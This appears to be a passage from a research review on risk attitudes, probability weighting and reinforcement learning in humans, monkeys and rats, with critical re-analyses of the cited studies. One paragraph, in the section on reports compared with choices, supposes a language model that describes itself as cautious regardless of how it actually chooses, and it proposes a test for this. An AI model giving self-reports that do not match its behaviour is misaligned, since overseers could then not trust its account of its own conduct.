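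The computer then replaced €24 with x₁ and searched for x₂, and so on up to x₅. The right-hand side never changes, so each step from one amount to the next adds the same utility, whatever the value of w. If utility is linear, the amounts are evenly spaced. The average amounts were nearly evenly spaced, at 24, 60, 90, 125, 164 and 204, and the median exponent of the utility function was 0.99.

In the second stage, each participant chose between a lottery over x₁ and x₅ and a sure amount. Aydogan and Gao used her measured utility to set the sure amount so that she would be indifferent if she weighted probabilities linearly. Choosing the lottery therefore indicated that she overweighted the probability of the larger prize, and choosing the sure amount that she underweighted it.

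The readers' weighting curve had the usual inverted S shape. The samplers overweighted rare outcomes significantly less, but their curve did not reverse. Their choices did not differ significantly from linear weighting at 5%, 10%, 90% or 95%. But at 50%, 36 of the 43 samplers underweighted the chance of the larger prize, as did a similar share of the readers (38 of 45).

Aydogan and Gao also fitted a weighting function with separate parameters for curvature and elevation. The curvature parameter, which is 1 when the curve has no S shape in either direction, averaged 0.43 for readers and 0.61 for samplers. The group estimates imply these weights:

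| Probability | Weight after reading | Weight after sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.67 |

At 5% the samplers' weight is almost exactly linear, but at 20% and 50% it is further from linear than the readers' weight. Sampling hardly straightened the curve as a whole, since the average distance from the diagonal over the seven probabilities is 0.19 for samplers and 0.21 for readers. The difference in curvature is uncertain because its 95% interval includes zero.

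Individuals varied a good deal. The inverted S described 51% of readers and 42% of samplers. The opposite shape, which underweights small chances and overweights large ones, described 9% of readers and 23% of samplers. An average curve can therefore lie near the diagonal even when individuals deviate from it in opposite directions.

### Gambles with even odds

If the gap came only from rare events, it would disappear when both outcomes of a gamble are equally likely. Ludvig and Spetch tested this with four coloured doors. One always gave 20 points, and another gave 0 or 40 with equal probability. The other two took away the same amounts. The same people also made these choices from description, with the gamble shown as a pie chart.

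Of the 62 people in the first experiment, 56 passed an attention check. When they read the odds, they avoided the gamble for gains and took it for losses, as prospect theory predicts. After learning from the doors, they did the reverse. Sampling error can't explain this, because the risky doors gave their better outcome 51.6% of the time for gains and 50.3% for losses. Many participants also stated the correct odds afterwards. In a second experiment, the 27 people analyzed learned from the doors in a separate training period, then made choices without further feedback. They again gambled more for gains than for losses.

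Unequal learning rates for good and bad surprises can't explain the reversal either. Subtracting 40 points from every outcome turns the winning gamble into the losing gamble and the sure gain into the sure loss. A learner that transforms its prediction errors is translation invariant, so it would prefer the gamble in both cases or in neither.

A reward curve that gets steeper as amounts grow can produce the reversal. With an exponent of 1.2, the even chance of winning 40 points is worth a sure 22.4 points, and the even chance of losing 40 is as bad as a sure loss of 22.4. Ludvig and Spetch suggest such a curve, and their explanation is that people may remember the largest wins and losses best, which gives the most extreme outcomes in the task too much influence on their choices.

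In *A learning mechanism shaping risk preferences and a preliminary test*, Oba, Katahira and Ohira (2021) expected the same reversal but didn't find it. Their 51 participants learned about a sure ¥10 and an even chance of ¥0 or ¥20, some starting with gains and others with losses, before switching. They chose the gamble 36.5% of the time for gains and 48.8% for losses. They were therefore more cautious about gains, as people are when they read the odds.

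The arrangement of the tasks may explain the disagreement. Ludvig and Spetch mixed gains and losses in one session, so 40 was the best outcome and 0 was in the middle. Oba and colleagues put them in separate blocks. In the gains block, 0 was the worst outcome and 20 the best, so a tendency to remember extremes would apply equally to both outcomes of the gamble. This would remove the reversal but would not by itself make people avoid the gamble.

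*Outcome uncertainty influences probability perception and risk attitudes* (Elston, Mackenzie and Mittelstädt, 2021) made the comparison more direct by offering people a choice between a partly filled bar and an emoji with the same chance of winning or losing a single point. The filled part of the bar showed the probability, but people could learn the emoji's probability only from experience. The early studies imply that people should prefer the bar for unlikely gains and the emoji for likely ones.

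In two experiments with 60 people each, participants preferred the emoji for gains and the bar for losses at all the probabilities tested (20%, 50% and 80%). The preference was strongest at 50%. A curved utility function can't explain this, because both options offered the same single point. Elston and colleagues suggest that the emojis seemed riskier because their outcomes were more uncertain. However, participants weren't told what the filling meant, so they had to learn what the bars meant from outcomes too. The experiments therefore compare an option that shows a cue to its probability with one that doesn't, which is not quite a comparison between description and experience.

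### Fitting a learning rule to choices

Researchers can't tell from the shape of an average preference which part of the learning update is nonlinear, but a sequence of choices gives them more information. In 2012, Niv, Edlund, Dayan and O'Doherty found that unequal learning rates explained people's attitudes to risk over gains better than a nonlinear reward did.

Shen and colleagues then tested a more general function of the prediction error. Thirty people played stockbrokers for 80 rounds of three decisions, investing 0, 1, 2 or 3 euros each time. The reward was the change in the stock's price multiplied by the investment. The investment also determined which of seven market states came next.

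High investments throughout a round led to the best path, with an expected total of 90 and the largest spread of outcomes. Low investments led to an expected loss of 9.75. Seventeen people mainly followed the best path, six mainly followed the worst, and seven showed no clear preference. Shen and colleagues conclude that more than 40% of the players behaved in ways the standard model fails to explain. The paths alone aren't enough to prove this, because a linear learner with unlucky early outcomes can also settle on a poor path. Comparing the models on the full sequence of choices is a better test.

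They compared three models. The first was standard Q-learning, the second applied a power function to the prediction error, and the third applied it to the reward. In both nonlinear models, the exponent and the multiplier could differ between positive and negative values. The measure of fit was the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = −2L + K × ln(n),

where L is the log-likelihood of the choices, K the number of fitted parameters and n the number of choices. A lower score is better, and the second term penalises extra parameters. Relative to standard Q-learning, the score was −500.14 with the curve on the prediction error and −23.10 with the curve on the reward.

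These figures are presumably totals for all 30 players. Choosing at random 240 times among four amounts gives a −2L of only 665, so an average improvement of 500 per person would be implausible. If −500.14 is a total, the improvement is about 17 points per person.

The comparison puts the model with a curve on the reward at somewhat of a disadvantage, because one of its parameters is redundant. Doubling both of its multipliers doubles every Q-value, but doubling the softmax temperature as well leaves the choices unchanged. The BIC still adds a penalty of ln(240) = 5.5 points per person for the redundant parameter, or 164 points for 30 people. Without that penalty, the model's score would be about −188, still much worse than −500.

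Even so, the result doesn't establish that the exponent matters. The winning model also allowed unequal learning rates, which could explain part or all of the improvement. Shen and colleagues don't report a score for the special case with exponents of 1, where only the learning rates can differ.

Most fitted exponents were below 1 for both positive and negative errors. Shen and colleagues read this as risk aversion for positive errors and risk seeking for negative ones, and so as consistent with prospect theory. But exponents below 1 on the prediction error produce the opposite of prospect theory's inverted-S probability weighting curve. With equal learning rates and an exponent of 0.8 for both kinds of error, a 10% chance of a prize gets a weight of 0.06 and a 90% chance gets 0.94. The players would therefore underweight rare gains, which fits the early studies of experience better than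 it fits prospect theory.

They also calculated the difference between each player's fitted valuation and the average reward the player had received, as a share of the range of rewards. The difference was small for players who followed the best path. For the others, the valuation was too low by an average of 10% of the range. A small difference is compatible with linear learning but doesn't prove it. With equal learning rates, a power function gives an even chance a weight of 0.5 whatever the exponent, so it can look linear when outcomes are roughly symmetric.

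Oba and colleagues did compare the components separately, again using a score for which lower is better:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard update | 16,869 |
| Curved reward | 16,571 |
| Unequal learning rates | 16,490 |
| Both | 16,150 |
| Both, with separate parameters for gains and losses | 15,697 |

The best model in this experiment needed both a curved reward and unequal learning rates. It also needed different parameters for gains and losses, so it is closer to two learning rules than one. Simulations by Oba and colleagues suggest that the fitting procedure could distinguish a curved reward from unequal learning rates, which addresses the earlier worry that the first can look like the second.

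Shen and colleagues also scanned their players with functional MRI, which measures neural activity indirectly through changes in blood oxygen. Prediction errors from the fitted nonlinear model correlated with activity in the ventral striatum, a region that earlier studies had linked to reward prediction errors. The model's Q-values correlated negatively with activity in the insula, the striatum and the cingulate cortex. Q-values from standard Q-learning did not correlate significantly with activity anywhere, even at a lenient threshold.

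Shen and colleagues infer that a nonlinear response to prediction errors is enough to produce sensitivity to risk, so the brain needs no separate record of the variance. The scans support this only weakly. The prediction errors correlated above 0.7 with the rewards, and the analysis didn't include reward as a separate variable, so the striatal signal could partly reflect reward. One model's Q-values showed a significant correlation and the other's didn't, but that doesn't show that the two correlations differ.

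### Equations recovered from stated estimates

*Data-driven equation discovery reveals nonlinear reinforcement learning in humans* (LaFollette, Yuval and colleagues, 2025) used an algorithm to find a short equation that predicted how people's estimates changed. The algorithm started with a set of possible terms, such as the latest reward and the previous estimate, rather than a list of rival models.

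The data were stated probability estimates, not choices. Participants played inspectors at a phone factory. On each of 100 trials they saw whether a phone worked, then stated the probability that the next one would work. The true probability drifted over time, and an answer within 5% of it earned a $0.03 bonus. The first study had 455 participants, and the second, where the probability drifted faster, had 177.

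Let r be 1 for a working phone and 0 for a defective one, and let Q be the stated probability. The equation for the first study was

change in Q = 0.11r − 0.24Q².

In the second study the coefficients were 0.10 and 0.17. The standard update would change the estimate by a(r − Q), which has the same coefficient for both terms and no squared term. At a stated probability of 0.2, a working phone raises the estimate by 0.10 and a defective one lowers it by 0.01. At 0.8, a defective phone lowers it by 0.15, and even a working one lowers it by 0.04.

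If the true probability p stayed the same, Q would settle near √(0.46p), which is 0.21 for a 10% chance, 0.64 for a 90% chance and 0.68 for a certainty. People would thus overestimate low probabilities and underestimate high ones. LaFollette and colleagues find this pattern in the supplement, where they plot people's stated estimates against the true probabilities.

The equation explained about 20% of the variation in the changes in both studies, compared with 14% and 17% for the standard update. Other causes could produce some of the same pattern. When the true probability reaches an extreme, it has usually just come from nearer the middle, so any learner that lags behind will give an estimate closer to the middle. Careless answers would also tend to be followed by less extreme ones, even after a working phone. In the supplement, however, the algorithm recovered the correct equation from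 simulated learners with moderate noise, given enough trials.

A distorted estimate need not lead to distorted choices. Suppose a learner applies this equation to rewards of any size. The average change is zero when Q² is about 0.46px for a lottery that pays x with probability p, and when Q² = 0.46y for a sure reward of y. The two Q-values are therefore equal when y is about px, the lottery's expected value. Fluctuations in Q make the lottery slightly less attractive, but otherwise the learner is risk-neutral, even though it would overstate a 10% chance as 21%.

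LaFollette and colleagues tested the equation on choices in a second phase. They built it into existing models of more complex tasks, and the modified models predicted behaviour better than the previous ones in eight of nine published datasets. This supports the equation as a description of learning from trial to trial. It doesn't show that the people in those datasets had a curved long-run attitude to risk, because the equation implies almost no such curvature.

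### Whether experience makes choices more linear

People who learn from outcomes tend to overweight rare outcomes less than people who read descriptions of the odds, so in this respect they are closer to linear. Part of that difference remains when both groups have the same information. The evidence is mixed on whether their probability weighting as a whole is closer to linear.

Aydogan and Gao review earlier studies that disagree. Abdellaoui and colleagues found that people overweight small probabilities less after experience than after description, and that they show a general pessimism, which the researchers attribute to unknown odds. Glöckner and colleagues, and Kellen and colleagues, found a stronger inverted S after experience than after description. Haines and colleagues refitted the data from Kellen and colleagues and showed that the result depends on how the observer models learning.

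The best evidence for convergence comes from a study by Ert and Haruvy, which Aydogan and Gao also review. People who repeatedly chose between gambles and received feedback moved towards risk neutrality. But the study's measure of risk aversion assumes linear probability weighting, so it could not show whether the utility and probability weighting curves had both become straight or had offset each other.

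Utility is even less certain than weighting. Aydogan and Gao measured it from described lotteries and used the result for both groups. If Ludvig and Spetch are right that experience has its own utility curve, some of the weights estimated for the sampling group are wrong. To settle this, an experimenter would have to measure utility from experience too, with prizes of several sizes that appear at frequencies matching their true odds. The existing results support linear weighting as a reasonable approximation for rare outcomes that people have seen at their true frequency, but not as a general description of how people choose after learning.

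## Animal choices and brain recordings

Nobody can tell a monkey or a rat that a lottery pays out one time in ten. Garcia and colleagues point out that even when an experimenter displays the odds as a coloured bar, a monkey has to learn what the bar means from the outcomes that follow it. Animals therefore never make a pure decision from description. They also get far more experience than most human participants, often thousands of trials each, so any curvature in their choices is unlikely to come from small samples. Experimenters can also record from an animal's neurons, or silence them, to look for the step at which the curvature arises.

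A monkey that has learned what bar length means can value a gamble it has never seen. It must therefore generalise from the cues, whereas a simple Q-value learner looks up a stored number for each gamble.

### Monkeys that seek risk

Farashahi, Azab and colleagues (2018), in *On the flexibility of basic risk attitudes in monkeys*, analysed the choices of three male macaques in two tasks. In the juice task (108,272 trials), a monkey chose between two bars by looking at one of them. The colour of part of the bar showed the prize, about 165 or 240 microlitres, and the size of that part showed the probability of winning it. A grey bar meant 125 microlitres for sure. In the token task (66,500 trials), most bars had two possible outcomes, ranging from a loss of two tokens to a gain of three. Six tokens earned 300 microlitres.

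The monkeys chose the option with the higher expected value on 81–85% of juice trials and 74–79% of token trials, so they had learned what the bars meant. When the expected values were equal, they consistently chose the riskier option. They also preferred a gamble with equal chances of winning or losing the same number of tokens over a guarantee of neither gaining nor losing any.

Farashahi and colleagues fitted a power function for utility and a version of Prelec's weighting function whose only parameter is curvature. The table shows their median estimates and the implied weights.

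| | Juice task | Token task |
|---|---|---|
| Utility exponent for gains | 2.95 | 1.58 |
| Prelec curvature | 1.57 | 1.14 |
| Weight of a 10% chance | 0.025 | 0.075 |
| Weight of a 50% chance | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Weight of a 90% chance | 0.97 | 0.93 |

Both exponents are above 1, so each extra drop or token adds more utility than the one before. The weighting curve is S-shaped in the juice task and nearly linear in the token task, where including it barely improved the fit. Neither task produced prospect theory's inverted S. Utility affects the monkeys' attitude to risk more than probability weighting does. In the juice task, a 10% probability has a weight of only 0.025, yet these estimates make a 10% chance of 240 microlitres worth a sure 68 microlitres, almost three times its expected value.

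The rules of the token task could explain some of the curvature. Tokens beyond six did not carry over, so a monkey with five gained no more from winning three than from winning one. The count could not fall below zero, so a monkey with none lost nothing when the outcome was minus two. Under these rules, even an animal with linear utility for juice should value tokens nonlinearly and take some gambles that make it seem to like losses. Farashahi and colleagues tested a different explanation, that the monkeys did not treat a lost token as a loss because every trial also gave them a little juice. Models based on that assumption fitted worse.

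### A utility curve that changes with the task

Two monkeys did both tasks, and each had a significantly more convex utility curve for juice than for tokens. A token was worth 50 microlitres of juice, so gains in the token task ranged from 50 to 150 microlitres, mostly below those in the juice task. A fixed power function would have the same exponent at every reward size, but a fixed curve of another shape could produce different fitted exponents over different ranges.

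The results of *Macaques are risk-averse in a freely moving foraging task* are harder to fit with one curve. Two macaques strongly sought risk when they gambled for juice at a computer, with utility exponents of 2.28 and 3.63. The same animals strongly avoided risk when they moved about freely and decided when to leave a patch of food, with exponents of 0.55 and 0.74. An exponent fitted in one task is therefore a poor guide to what the same animal will do in another.

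Part of the change may come from how the animal compares options. Farashahi and colleagues added a factor that gives extra weight to the gamble with the larger prize. They suggest it could reflect attention, though the experiment did not manipulate attention. In the juice task, the factor was 0.63, where 0.5 would mean equal weight, and adding it lowered the utility exponent from 2.95 to 1.74. In the token task, a similar factor for the larger outcome within each gamble lowered the exponent from 1.58 to 1.43. The two utility curves became more alike, though both stayed convex.

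*Contextual Factors Explain Risk-Seeking Preferences in Rhesus Monkeys* (Heilbronner and Hayden, 2013) attributes the macaques' preference for risk to very small stakes, rapid repetition and learning from experience. In *Risky business*, Xu and Kralik (2014) raised the stakes, replaced juice with pieces of food and gave fewer trials per session. Their monkeys still preferred the risky option unless the safe one had a higher expected value, so small stakes can't be the whole explanation.

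### Rats and rare extreme outcomes

A single extreme outcome can outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones, which makes it a hard case for a learner that averages. Degoulet, Willem and colleagues (2024), in *Specific Sensitivity to Rare and Extreme Events*, gave 20 rats about 6,000 choices each among four holes. A poke brought either sugar pellets or a time-out, during which the holes stopped working. The experimenters combined two schedules of gains with two schedules of time-outs to make the four options:

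| Schedule | 50% | 40% | 10% | Rare event (under 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains with a jackpot | 1 pellet | 3 | 12 | 80 |
| Gains without a jackpot | 2 pellets | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Time-outs with an extreme loss | 3 seconds | 9 | 36 | 240 |
| Time-outs without an extreme loss | 6 seconds | 12 | 15 | 15 |

Excluding the rare 240-second time-out, the average time-out is 8.7 seconds on the schedule with that extreme loss and 9.3 seconds on the other. A rat that ignored the rare event would therefore choose the schedule with the extreme loss. A linear learner would avoid it if more than about 0.27% of the time-outs on that schedule lasted 240 seconds.

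Thirteen of the 20 rats almost completely avoided the options that could bring a 240-second time-out, and about half of those 13 avoided them on more than 90% of trials. The 13 rats chose the options with a jackpot only part of the time. Five rats showed no difference between avoiding extreme losses and seeking extreme gains, and the other two fitted neither pattern.

Expected value favours avoiding the long time-out if it happens often enough, so avoiding it isn't in itself a departure from expected value. A standard Q-learner has trouble avoiding it because the effect of each long time-out on its estimates fades. With a learning rate of 0.1, a 240-second time-out raises its estimate of the option's average time-out by about 23 seconds. After 35 more ordinary time-outs from the same option, less than 0.6 seconds of that increase remains, and the learner again values the option above the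 safer one.

Standard Q-learning fitted almost all the rats poorly. Degoulet and colleagues added one constant to the value of the two options that could bring a jackpot and another to the value of the two that could bring the extreme loss. The best model for 17 of the 20 rats used these constants. For 11 of the 13 rats that avoided extreme losses, the best model left rare events out of the Q-values and gave the extreme loss a negative constant. The constants affect the rat's choices without changing how Q-values are updated.

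eLife published the paper with its reviews, and its editors call the evidence for a specific sensitivity to rare events "incomplete". One reviewer points out that the schedules also differ in variance and in their less rare outcomes, such as 36 seconds against 15. The constants raise or lower the probability of choosing a pair of holes, so they could reflect any of these differences. An even more basic problem is that the experimenters assigned the two options without the extreme loss to each rat's two favourite holes from training, and in many rats those holes attracted about 90% of choices. Degoulet and colleagues reply that the rats spread their choices over several options, but a rat with two favourite holes would do that too. The poor fit of standard Q-learning could therefore come from a habit of choosing certain holes as well as from a response to rare losses.

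### Dopamine and the slope of the utility curve

Brain recordings offer another way to distinguish a curve applied to the reward from one applied to the prediction error. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire more when a reward is better than predicted and less when it is worse, which is why many researchers treat their firing as a prediction error.

Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014), in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, began by measuring the utility curves of two monkeys. They found the certainty equivalent of an even chance of 0.1 or 1.2 millilitres of juice and placed it halfway up the utility scale. On one day it was 0.76 millilitres, and they used that amount as an outcome in new gambles to find the points a quarter and three quarters of the way up, then repeated the process to find further points. In both monkeys the curve was convex for small amounts,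 then straight, then concave for large amounts. The procedure assumes that an even chance has a weight of 0.5, and a different weight would change the measured shape.

They then recorded from 83 dopamine neurons while the monkeys received juice without having to choose. Cues announced one of three gambles, each with two equally likely amounts: 0.1 or 0.4 millilitres, 0.5 or 0.8, and 0.9 or 1.2. In each gamble, the larger amount was 0.15 millilitres above the average. The neurons' response to the larger amount was about twice as large in the middle gamble as in the other two, with an effect size of 1.4 against 0.7 and 0.6. The three responses would have been equal if the neurons responded to the physical amount. The utility curve is steepest in the range of the middle gamble, so the neurons followed marginal utility, the extra utility that a little more juice adds.

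This pattern matches a curve on the reward. The prediction error is then u(r) − Q, and after a win it equals half the difference in utility between the two outcomes. A curve on the prediction error alone would not produce the pattern. The gambles differ only by a shift of 0.4 millilitres, so under translation invariance the learner's errors would be the same in all three. The curve could instead be on the whole target, since no later reward followed the juice to distinguish the two cases. The result holds only for good surprises. For bad ones, the relationship with marginal utility was not significant across the recorded neurons in either monkey.

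### Unequal responses to good and bad surprises

The 2012 imaging study by Niv, Edlund, Dayan and O'Doherty instead favours unequal learning rates, which explained people's choices better than a nonlinear reward or the standard update did. According to the review *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, people learned about stimuli with equal average rewards but different variances, and those who learned faster from bad surprises avoided risk more. The researchers could also estimate the learned value of each stimulus from prediction-error signals in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum.

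If a person learns faster from bad surprises than from good ones, the learned value of a gamble already reflects aversion to risk. For example, if they learn 1.5 times as fast from bad surprises, the learned value of an even chance of 0 or 40 points settles at 16 instead of 20. A win then produces a prediction error of 24, and a loss produces one of −16. But a concave curve applied to the reward would also lower the gamble's learned value relative to that of a sure 20 points. The scans are therefore consistent with both explanations, and the evidence for unequal learning rates comes mainly from comparing models.

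*Computational parametric mapping of functional neuroimaging data* estimates this asymmetry separately for small volumes of the nucleus accumbens. In its pilot participant, the evidence generally favoured the standard model, though some volumes on the right side looked more "optimistic" than those on the left. These results come from one person, so they are weak evidence about people in general.

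Fujimoto and Minamimoto (2019), in *Trait and State-Dependent Risk Attitude of Monkeys*, gave three monkeys a separate visual cue for each reward condition, such as a 25% chance of four drops of juice, and inferred each cue's value from the monkeys' performance. The monkeys weighted probabilities nonlinearly, but their weighting curve was simpler than the S-shaped curve found in earlier studies and closer to the single bend that unequal learning rates produce.

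A brain may have more than one ratio of learning rates. In a common version of distributional reinforcement learning, many units each have their own Q-value and their own ratio, so some are optimistic and others pessimistic. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports signs of this variety in the anterior cingulate cortex of monkeys, a region at the front of the brain, but little evidence of it in the other regions tested. In one of its datasets, two monkeys learned about four cues whose values changed every five to nine trials. Of 240 neurons recorded in the anterior cingulate, 94 responded to prediction errors.

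The effect of this variety on choice depends on how the brain combines the units. Suppose one unit learns nine times as fast from bad surprises, a second learns equally fast from both, and a third learns nine times as fast from good surprises. Their Q-values for a 10% chance of 10 points are then 0.12, 1 and 5. If choice depends on the balanced unit, the animal is risk-neutral. If it depends on the plain average of all three, a 10% chance has a weight of 0.20, a 50% chance 0.50 and a 90% chance 0.80, which is an inverted S, although no single unit has one. An animal's attitude to risk therefore can't be inferred just from finding neurons with different asymmetries.

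### Changing the choice without changing the value

Moeller, Grohn and colleagues, in *An association between prediction errors and risk-seeking* (2021), propose that a surprise just before a choice can change how much risk a person takes, without changing any stored value. Their theory starts from the idea that dopamine both teaches and influences choice directly. The learner keeps an ordinary Q-value for each option and also a spread S, which tracks the average size of its prediction errors. When the options appear, they may be better or worse than the average option, and this produces a prediction error δ before the choice. The strength of each option is then

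A = Q + tanh(ωδ) × S.

The tanh function keeps the multiplier between −1 and 1 and gives it the same sign as δ, and ω sets how strongly surprise affects the choice. A wide spread is therefore attractive after a good surprise and unattractive after a bad one.

To test this, Moeller and colleagues had people choose between pictures that paid an average of 60 or 40 points, with a standard deviation of 20 (risky) or 5 (safe). The four pictures average 50 points, so a pair of 60-point pictures is a good surprise of 10 points, and a pair of 40-point pictures is a bad surprise of 10 points. S settles near 16 for a risky picture and 4 for a safe one. If the multiplier is 0.2 after the good surprise and −0.2 after the bad one, the strengths are 63.2 for risky and 60.8 for safe in the 60-point pair, and 36.8 for risky and 39.2 for safe in the 40-point pair.

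As predicted, people took more risks when both pictures were good than when both were bad. Unequal learning rates can't produce this difference, because the two pairs differ only by a fixed 20 points. The theory may also explain why Ludvig and Spetch's participants gambled more for gains than for losses, while Oba and colleagues' participants did not. A choice between gains is a good surprise only if gains and losses are mixed in one session, as they were in Ludvig and Spetch's experiment.

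Ludvig and Spetch's explanation, that people remember extreme outcomes best, predicts the same result for Moeller and colleagues' task, because the risky 60-point picture gives the highest rewards and the risky 40-point picture gives the lowest. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by creating the surprise differently, such as with an unrelated bonus just before the choice. The role of dopamine is also inferred from the theory, since the experiment tested people's choices.

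An experiment on rats gives more direct evidence that attitudes to risk can change at the moment of choice. In *The rat frontal orienting field dynamically encodes value for economic decisions*, Bao, Zhu and colleagues (2023) let rats choose between a small sure reward and a lottery with a fixed probability, while a tone indicated the size of the lottery's prize. Nineteen of the 22 rats were risk-averse. The rats chose the lottery much less when the experimenters used a drug to silence both sides of the frontal orienting field, a region of the frontal cortex. They were then indifferent between the two options when the lottery's expected value exceeded the sure reward by 154 microlitres of water, up from 51.

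Bao and colleagues also silenced the region with light on some trials within a session. The rats chose the lottery less often on those trials, though the effect was smaller than with the drug. Relearning can't explain a change that appears and disappears from one trial to the next. In the fitted model, this change appears as a lower utility exponent. Recordings also showed that some neurons in the region fire more as the lottery's value rises. But because the lottery's probability was always the same, a lower weight on that probability could have moved the indifference point just as far.

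The model also includes a habit of choosing one side of the gamble regardless of the tone. One rat looked risk-neutral because its habit of taking the lottery offset a concave utility curve.

### From firing rates to learning

Niv, Duff and Dayan (2005), in *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning*, point out that dopamine neurons fire so slowly at rest that their firing can't fall much. Stauffer and colleagues put the firing range for good surprises at about five times the range for bad ones. Suppose a linear learner faces an even chance of 0 or 10 points, with errors of 5 and −5. Its neurons' firing rises by 5 units after a win and falls by 1 after a loss. The same recorded firing could go with different weights for the even chance. If learning follows the firing directly, good surprises count five times as much as bad ones and the weight is 0.83. If later stages of the brain scale up the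 falls to compensate, the weight is 0.5.

The asymmetry can also create signals that the brain doesn't use. Niv, Duff and Dayan show that when experimenters average firing over many trials with uncertain rewards, the average appears to climb steadily before the outcome, even if the neurons only signal prediction errors. Researchers had interpreted such a climb as a measure of uncertainty.

The monkeys in Stauffer and colleagues' study had seen each gamble more than 10,000 times before the recordings, so their learned values had probably settled. The neurons' responses show how the brain responds to a surprise at that stage, but not how much the surprise changes a learned value. To measure that change, an experimenter would have to record neurons while an animal learns about a new lottery, and check whether the size of each response predicts the next change in the animal's choices.

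## Reports compared with choices, in people and in language models

An experimenter can ask a person, but not a monkey or a rat, what a lottery is worth to her. Her answer is good evidence of the value she has learned only if it comes from whatever drives her choices. A simple learner that printed its Q-values would give reports that match its choices, but it could not report the probability of a win, because it stores only Q-values. A person who reports that probability must therefore use something other than a Q-value, such as her memory of individual outcomes.

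### Four causes of a mismatch

People may base a report on information that doesn't affect their choices. In the earlier example, a person whose learned value for a lottery was 2 points said it was worth 1, because a friend had told her the odds. Shop prices can have a similar effect. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences Elicited with Choice* finds that the context of a decision, such as the presence of a third option, affects choices more than it affects the prices people say they would pay or accept. The proposed explanation is that people think of market prices when they name a price. It predicts this difference only for products whose features correlate with market prices, and 22 studies test that prediction.

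An experimenter can test for the influence of outside information by changing it while keeping the experienced outcomes the same. If the friend gave different odds, the person's report would change, but choices that depend only on her learned value would not.

A report can also use a different scale from the learned value. Suppose a person has learned values of 1, 5 and 9 for three lotteries but rates them 3, 5 and 7 because she avoids the ends of the rating scale. An observer who took the ratings literally would underestimate how much the lotteries differ for her, but would still get their order right. Any rule that gives larger values larger ratings preserves the order, so if she rates one lottery above another but reliably chooses the lower-rated one, the scale alone can't explain the mismatch.

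Researchers use a similar test to find out whether context changes only people's ratings or also how they represent the items. According to *How many calories were in those hamburgers again*, people's ratings spread out more in the part of the range where the items are close together. This might reflect only how people use the scale, but in some earlier experiments, changing the spacing changed the order of the ratings, which implies that it changed the representations too.

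In other cases the report is accurate and the stored value is out of date. Someone who has just eaten may truthfully say she doesn't want a biscuit and still reach for one, because she learned the value of reaching while she was hungry. To test for this, an experimenter changes what a person or animal wants, then offers the choice before they can relearn the value of each option. If the choice depends on the old value, a person's report should change at once, before the choice does.

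An agent may learn its reports separately from its choices. Developers can reward a language model for the outcomes of its choices and also train it on written examples of how to describe itself. If the examples describe a cautious assistant, the model may call itself cautious regardless of how it has learned to choose. Developers can test whether the two are learned separately by training only the choices or only the reports and checking whether the other changes.

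### Rare events that people overestimate and underweight

Barron and Yechiam (2009), in *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, asked people to estimate probabilities while making choices. In the first study, 24 students chose 100 times between a sure loss of 3 points and a gamble with a 15% chance of losing 20 points. The expected loss was 3 points either way. After each choice the students saw the outcomes of both options, so the hot stove effect can't explain the results. They all saw the same sequence, with exactly 15 losses in 100 rounds, so sampling error can't explain them either. After each choice in the last 50 rounds, they also estimated the chance that the gamble would lose on the next round.

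The average estimate was 27%, although the gamble had lost on only about 16% of the rounds so far. If the chance of losing were 27%, the gamble would lose 5.4 points on average, but the students chose it on 80% of those rounds.

In Fox and Tversky's two-stage model, people first judge a probability and then apply prospect theory's weighting curve to it. With the median parameters for losses, a 27% chance of losing 20 points is as bad as losing 5.2 points for sure. The model therefore predicts that the students would take the sure loss of 3 points.

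In two further studies, students played 400 rounds and gave estimates in the second half. The experimenters paid each student for one round picked at random, so that a loss on one round would not affect how much the next round mattered. The table gives the results for the second half. The figures for the second study combine its loss and gain versions, which did not differ significantly.

| Study | Sure option | Gamble | Average estimate of the rare outcome | Gamble's expected value at that estimate | Share choosing the gamble |
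|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (24 students) | −3 | −20 with probability 15%, otherwise 0 | 27% | −5.4 | 80% |
| Second, losses (40 students in both versions) | −1.3 | −3 with probability 15%, otherwise −1 | 22% | −1.44 | 81% |
| Second, gains | 2.7 | 1 with probability 15%, otherwise 3 | 22% | 2.56 | 81% |
| Third (20 students) | 2.7 | 18 with probability 15%, otherwise 0 | 21% | 3.78 | 23% |

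In the third study the rare outcome was a large win. The students overestimated its probability too, but usually avoided the gamble. The overestimation therefore can't be due to losses being more memorable than gains.

The same person both overestimated and underweighted in 15 of 24 cases in the first study, 20 of 40 in the second and all 20 in the third, so the averages don't come from combining two separate groups of people.

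A linear learner can reproduce part of this pattern. Suppose a greedy learner with a learning rate of 0.5 faces the gamble in the first study and sees every outcome. Its Q-value for the gamble averages −3, the same as the sure loss, but is above −3 on 69% of rounds because recent outcomes usually don't include a loss. It would choose the gamble almost as often as the students, who chose it on 74% of the 100 rounds. But it would always take the sure loss right after the gamble lost, whereas the students gambled on 56% of those rounds. The learner's average Q-value corresponds to a 15% chance of losing, so it doesn't explain a report of 27%.

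Careless answers could explain some of the overestimation. On a scale from 0 to 100, there is more room for error above 15 than below it. If a fifth of the answers were random numbers and the rest were exactly 15, the average would be 22, the same as in the second study.

The estimates and the choices also responded differently to the latest outcome. In the first study, students put the chance of a loss at 18% just after a loss and at 28% otherwise. But they gambled slightly less after a loss (74% against 81% in the rounds with estimates), as if another loss had become more likely. Barron and Yechiam found the same pattern in the second study but not in the third, where the rare outcome was good. This pattern can't explain the whole mismatch, because even just after a loss, students overestimated the chance of a loss and still preferred the gamble.

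### Estimates that are really predictions

In *Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events*, Szollosi, Liang and colleagues (2019) argue that most people choose in line with their estimates but mistakenly believe the outcomes follow a pattern, so they report a prediction for the next round instead of a long-run probability.

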